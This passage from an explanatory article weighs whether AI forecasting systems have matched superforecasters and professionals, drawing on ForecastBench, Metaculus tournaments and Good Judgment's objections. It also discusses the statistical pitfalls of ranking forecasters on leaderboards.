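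*Anytime-valid* tests solve this by setting the threshold high enough that two equal forecasters have at most a 5% chance of crossing it, however often anyone checks. Kotawala found that this roughly doubled the threshold on MMLU-Pro and left one more pair of neighbouring models undecided. Organisers can instead keep the nightly table for information, publish official rankings on a few dates fixed in advance, and adjust the ordinary test for the number of dates.

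### Intervals, separate periods and comparisons fixed in advance

Uncertainty is easy to print next to each rank. The leaderboard in the slides for ForecastBench (2025) gives each entry a confidence interval and a p-value for its difference from first place. Both are useful, but the p-values tend to be too small because the leader is in first place partly by luck. Bosse and colleagues also report how often each model kept its rank when they resampled the questions, which is easier to understand. If the top entry stays first in only 30% of resamples, readers can see that the top few are effectively tied.

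These intervals reflect only the kinds of luck that the resampling accounts for. If all of an entry's questions depended on one election and it gambled on the right outcome, its interval will be narrow even though it was lucky.

Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. The forecast dates must change as well as the resolution dates, so that an event such as the 2024 election is still unknown in only one of the periods. In the coin example with three periods, a gambler must guess right every time to beat the honest forecaster, a one-in-eight chance. A team that submitted eight entries, one for each combination of guesses, would still be certain to win with one of them, so organisers would also have to limit entries per team or require more periods.

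Testing over several separate periods takes time, and many models are retired before it is done. A few periods also give a poor estimate of how much scores vary between them. With four periods, a 95% interval for the average extends about 3.2 standard errors on each side, instead of the usual two.

Organisers can avoid many of the corrections for multiple testing by specifying a comparison before the outcomes are known, including the two forecasters, the questions, the horizons, the scoring date and the size of gap that matters. This works well for a planned contest but less well for a leaderboard that new entries join every month. For a leaderboard, organisers can set a rule that covers future entries. For example, they could commit to comparing whichever entry leads on 1 January with the market price on questions from the next six months' rounds. The entry's score up to January then decides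 only whether it gets tested, so its earlier luck doesn't count towards the result.

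## Have language models matched the best human forecasters?

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. Good Judgment, looking at the same leaderboard, replied later that month that the claim came with "huge asterisks". The two organizations disagree mainly about the leaderboard's human forecasts, which were two years old, and about how well those forecasts can substitute for answers to questions that no superforecaster saw.

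### The 2024 survey

Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters for a nine-day exercise in July 2024. Each had to answer 20 questions picked at random from a set of 200. More than half the questions concerned data series and asked for forecasts at up to eight horizons, so a typical participant had to give nearly 100 probabilities. Roughly halfway through, the organisers let participants see one another's forecasts and reasoning, discuss them, and answer extra questions. Each question received at least three forecasts and about eight on average. The "superforecaster" entry on the leaderboard is the median of those forecasts.

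Karger and colleagues also recruited 500 members of the public through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Each person spent an hour forecasting 20 questions, so each question received about 49 forecasts. The Brier scores below cover horizons of up to 180 days.

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
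| Public median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown crowd prices | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not shown prices | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

The superforecasters' lead of 0.026 over the best model was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The market column is less reliable than it looks, though. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved even by August 2026, so at least 19 of the column's 76 questions were probably still open, and ForecastBench scored those against the crowd's forecast at the time.

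A reader of the 2025 update by Bastani and colleagues objected that the comparison is unfair to the models. The median of a crowd usually beats most of its members, and each model forecast alone. The public's result fits this objection, since ordinary people with three minutes per question matched the best model once Karger and colleagues pooled their forecasts.

### A parity date that kept moving

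Karger and colleagues made the first projection in 2024. They extrapolated the trend in models' scores against the computing power used to train them, and estimated that a model would match the superforecasters at about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations, but they did not project a date. The top of their 95% interval was nearly 900 times the bottom, so the estimate was very imprecise.

Dates came later. The institute has published three, and Metaculus added another in *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of its own research.

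| Published | What the trend line followed | Projected parity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best models' adjusted Brier score | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 |
| March 2026 | The same, with newer data | March 2027 | February 2026 to January 2028 |
| March 2026 | The same models on the Brier Index | May 2027 | April 2026 to May 2028 |
| May 2026 | Metaculus's single-prompt bots against its professionals | June 2027 | None given |

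Between October and March, a span of five months, the projected date moved four months later. The last two of those four months, from March to May 2027, came only from the change of scale. The date is sensitive to small errors because the models improve slowly. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models improve by 0.016 Brier points a year, so an error of 0.005 in the adjusted gap moves the date by almost four months.

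In October, they projected parity in June 2026 on dataset questions and in March 2026 on market questions, but not until November 2026 on the two combined. This is probably because different models led on each half, OpenAI's o3 on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 on market questions. The trend line for each half follows the models that lead on it, while the overall line depends on single models that are good at both.

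The Forecasting Research Institute warned that its intervals cover only the uncertainty in fitting a straight line to a small number of models and leave out the chance that progress isn't linear. People who answered its expert survey in early 2026 mostly expected a longer wait. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

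### The July 2026 announcement

Every projected date for overall parity was later than the July announcement, but the announcement used an easier standard. The projected dates are when the best models' trend line is expected to reach the superforecasters' score, while the announcement was only that the remaining gap was too small to detect.

The top AI entry came from Cassi AI, a forecasting company. Its system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them, so the objection about comparing one model with a crowd doesn't apply to it. For each leading system, the institute tested the hypothesis that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

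None of these p-values is close to the usual 0.05 threshold. But a high p-value is evidence of equality only if the test would have detected a real difference. If a system were truly worse than the superforecasters by one standard error of the comparison, a one-sided test at the 5% level would still miss the difference 74% of the time. If it were worse by two standard errors, the test would miss the difference 36% of the time. Fewer resolved questions mean a larger standard error, which makes it easier for a system to appear equal to the superforecasters.

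Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecaster median on market questions, the first named AI entry to do so, though one anonymous entry had done so too. The institute considered this especially important because market questions often call for judgment about one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up numbers. Dominus says the system passed the median on 29 June. The entry is labelled 10 May, so its 50-day wait ended that same day. By the announcement on 16 July, its forecasts had had at most 67 days to resolve, whereas the superforecasters' market questions had been resolving for two years.

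The institute cautioned that it had last surveyed superforecasters in 2024 and was relying on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable with time. It added that rankings could shift as more questions resolved. Many confidence intervals also overlapped substantially, so the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

An earlier paper, *AIA Forecaster* (2025), reported a Brier score of 0.108 in a backtest on two ForecastBench rounds that had already resolved, statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters' 0.111. *AI forecasting in 2026* calls this the most careful of several claims of parity but doesn't consider it conclusive. In the backtest, 1.65% of the search results leaked later information, and the accompanying live test had only 64 markets and no superforecasters.

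### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. But some of its objections are much stronger than others, so each needs a separate response.

The strongest reason for doubt is that the human baseline has not been updated since July 2024, as the institute concedes. Any comparison with a 2026 system depends on the difficulty adjustment and, for dataset questions, on a chain of intermediate models. Human forecasters may also have improved. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study of 991 people whose accuracy rose by 24–28% when they had a GPT-4 Turbo assistant, and a superforecaster working today would have far better tools.

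Good Judgment also objects to the conditions under which the superforecasters worked. In July it described them as "working largely alone, with minimal updating". Its April article said that they did not work in teams, which is too strong because the second half of the exercise allowed discussion. Eight forecasters per question is a small group by Good Judgment's standards, as even its basic commissions use 16 or more, but adding people would probably change little by itself. If each person's forecast typically differs from the group's view by 20 percentage points, independently of the others, the error left after averaging eight forecasts adds 0.005 to the Brier score, compared with 0.0025 for 16. Organised teamwork might help more, and Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams beat individuals.

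The objection about dataset questions is also fair. The superforecasters first saw the question templates in 2024, while developers have since had two years of resolved examples to tune their systems on. Such tuning is a legitimate way to get better at forecasting, but it makes the dataset portion of the benchmark a test of who has studied the templates. Good Judgment adds that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are much like dataset questions.

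Good Judgment's headline figure also depended on a design choice. In April it wrote that the best AI entry's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters', 0.059 against 0.039. Both numbers include the pool's average difficulty, which has since risen. If the August average were used instead, the AI entry's error would be about 33% larger than the superforecasters' for the same forecasts.

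### Ten professionals on the same questions

Metaculus runs a contest that avoids much of this argument. It published the spring results on 2 September 2026 in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026). The tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions that resolved between January and May. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their record on its site, answered 99 of them.

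Metaculus gave the professionals three days per question and the bots the last 90 minutes of that window, and hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It chose the ten bots that did best on questions the professionals had not answered, and combined each group's forecasts into a team forecast. It then scored the bot team against the professional team alone, using the peer score, the logarithmic measure described earlier.

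A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the table translates the average into probabilities by showing what the bots typically gave the actual outcome when the professionals gave it 60%.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Bots' equivalent of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 54% |
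| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 55% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 50% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 60% |

The summer row comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The row's interval is derived from the two-sided p-value of 0.935. The average is nearer zero than in spring, but the interval is wider, so the summer result is weaker evidence that the gap is small.

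A shared question set removes the need for difficulty adjustment or a chain of older models. Both teams get the same mix of topics, horizons and base rates, and the humans forecast in the same year as the machines. Good Judgment itself praised Metaculus in July for keeping its human benchmarks fresh, when the professionals had won every published comparison. A bot could still use news from the last 90 minutes that a professional who answered on the first day had missed. All the questions were short-range, so the contest can't show who forecasts better a year ahead.

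The big change came between mid-2025 and spring 2026, and it is far too large to be due to chance. The intervals also became much narrower, with about the same number of questions. They imply that the typical difference between the bots and the professionals on a single question fell from about 42 points to about 18, so the two teams now give much the same answers to individual questions.

Even when humans and bots answer the same questions, the result can depend on how the scores are summarized. Metaculus reports that the professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the spring questions, a lead that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the questions were independent. But the average gap was tiny, because the bots often won by larger margins. The average is the better guide. A forecaster who says 95% for events that happen 90% of the time will beat a rival who says 90% on nine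 questions in ten, but will have the worse average because they lose so much on the tenth.

The professionals did better against the bots in individual rankings than in team scores. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. But the professionals could read and discuss one another's forecasts during the contest, so their individual scores partly reflect teamwork. The bots had no such help. The best bot scored −4.5 alone against the professional team, compared with −1.25 for the ten bots together.

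Individual bots now place near the top of open contests. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer Metaculus Cup. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions.

### Level with humans, but not clearly better than the market

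A system can match superforecasters and still show no skill beyond the market price, because the two tests use different baselines. For example, two programs that both copied the price would get the same score, but neither would add any information to the price.

On ForecastBench's market questions, the superforecasters beat the price on the due date by 0.017 Brier points and Cassi beat it by 0.022. Neither lead was statistically significant after Dominus's correction for testing 527 entries. The two leads differ by only 0.005, about 0.4 standard errors, and confirming a difference that small would take roughly 50 times as many resolved questions for both the superforecasters and Cassi.

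Parity is even easier to reach on the overall score. A program that copied the current price for every market question and exactly matched the superforecasters on dataset questions would trail them by 0.017 on the market half, and so by about 0.009 overall. If the dataset comparison is as noisy as the market one, that gap is 1.4 standard errors, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.08. The program would count as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters even though it made no judgments of its own about the market questions.

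Good Judgment cites a similar result from the *Financial Times*, which compared an AI system with the market on US Federal Reserve interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI matched the market, and its written reasons showed that it had relied on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, for example by holding their forecast at 100% before the September 2025 cut while the market was in the low 90s. An advantage of that size improves the Brier score by less than 0.01 per meeting, and the Federal Reserve holds about eight scheduled meetings a year.

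Its evidence from the 2026 midterm elections has a related weakness. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (Good Judgment, 2026) scored both on 16 races, using forecasts from the day before the vote. The superforecasters averaged 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. About four-fifths of that lead comes from Iowa, Ohio, Michigan and Kansas, where the Democrats won and the superforecasters had given them a better chance than Polymarket did. One correct judgment about the national mood could explain most of the result, so the 16 races may be worth only a few independent questions.

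### The position in December 2026

The leading AI systems now forecast about as well as top professionals on questions that resolve within a few months. The Metaculus tournaments are the best evidence, because both sides answered the same questions. Nobody has shown that either side is ahead.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), a post from 19 November, goes further, stating that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions. The evidence supports "equal" well, but "beat" rests on open contests and the ForecastBench market ranking, and the professionals were still slightly ahead in the Metaculus results published 12 days later. Alexander is also describing specialised systems, and says ordinary chatbots are about six months behind them. This is consistent with the spring tournament, where the best of Metaculus's own single-prompt bots came 18th.

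The best human and AI forecasters can also both be wrong. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 the top forecasters of both kinds gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during the year. AI had solved one by the end of November. AI systems also struggle with conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash. When the institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year ago, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The institute is now preparing a new test.

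The institute planned a new superforecaster round and updated dataset questions for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. New human forecasts would let it compare people and current systems on the same questions for the first time since 2024. Good Judgment expects that repeating the old design would "merely reset the clock". It has called instead for a contest with regular updates and questions that real decision-makers choose.
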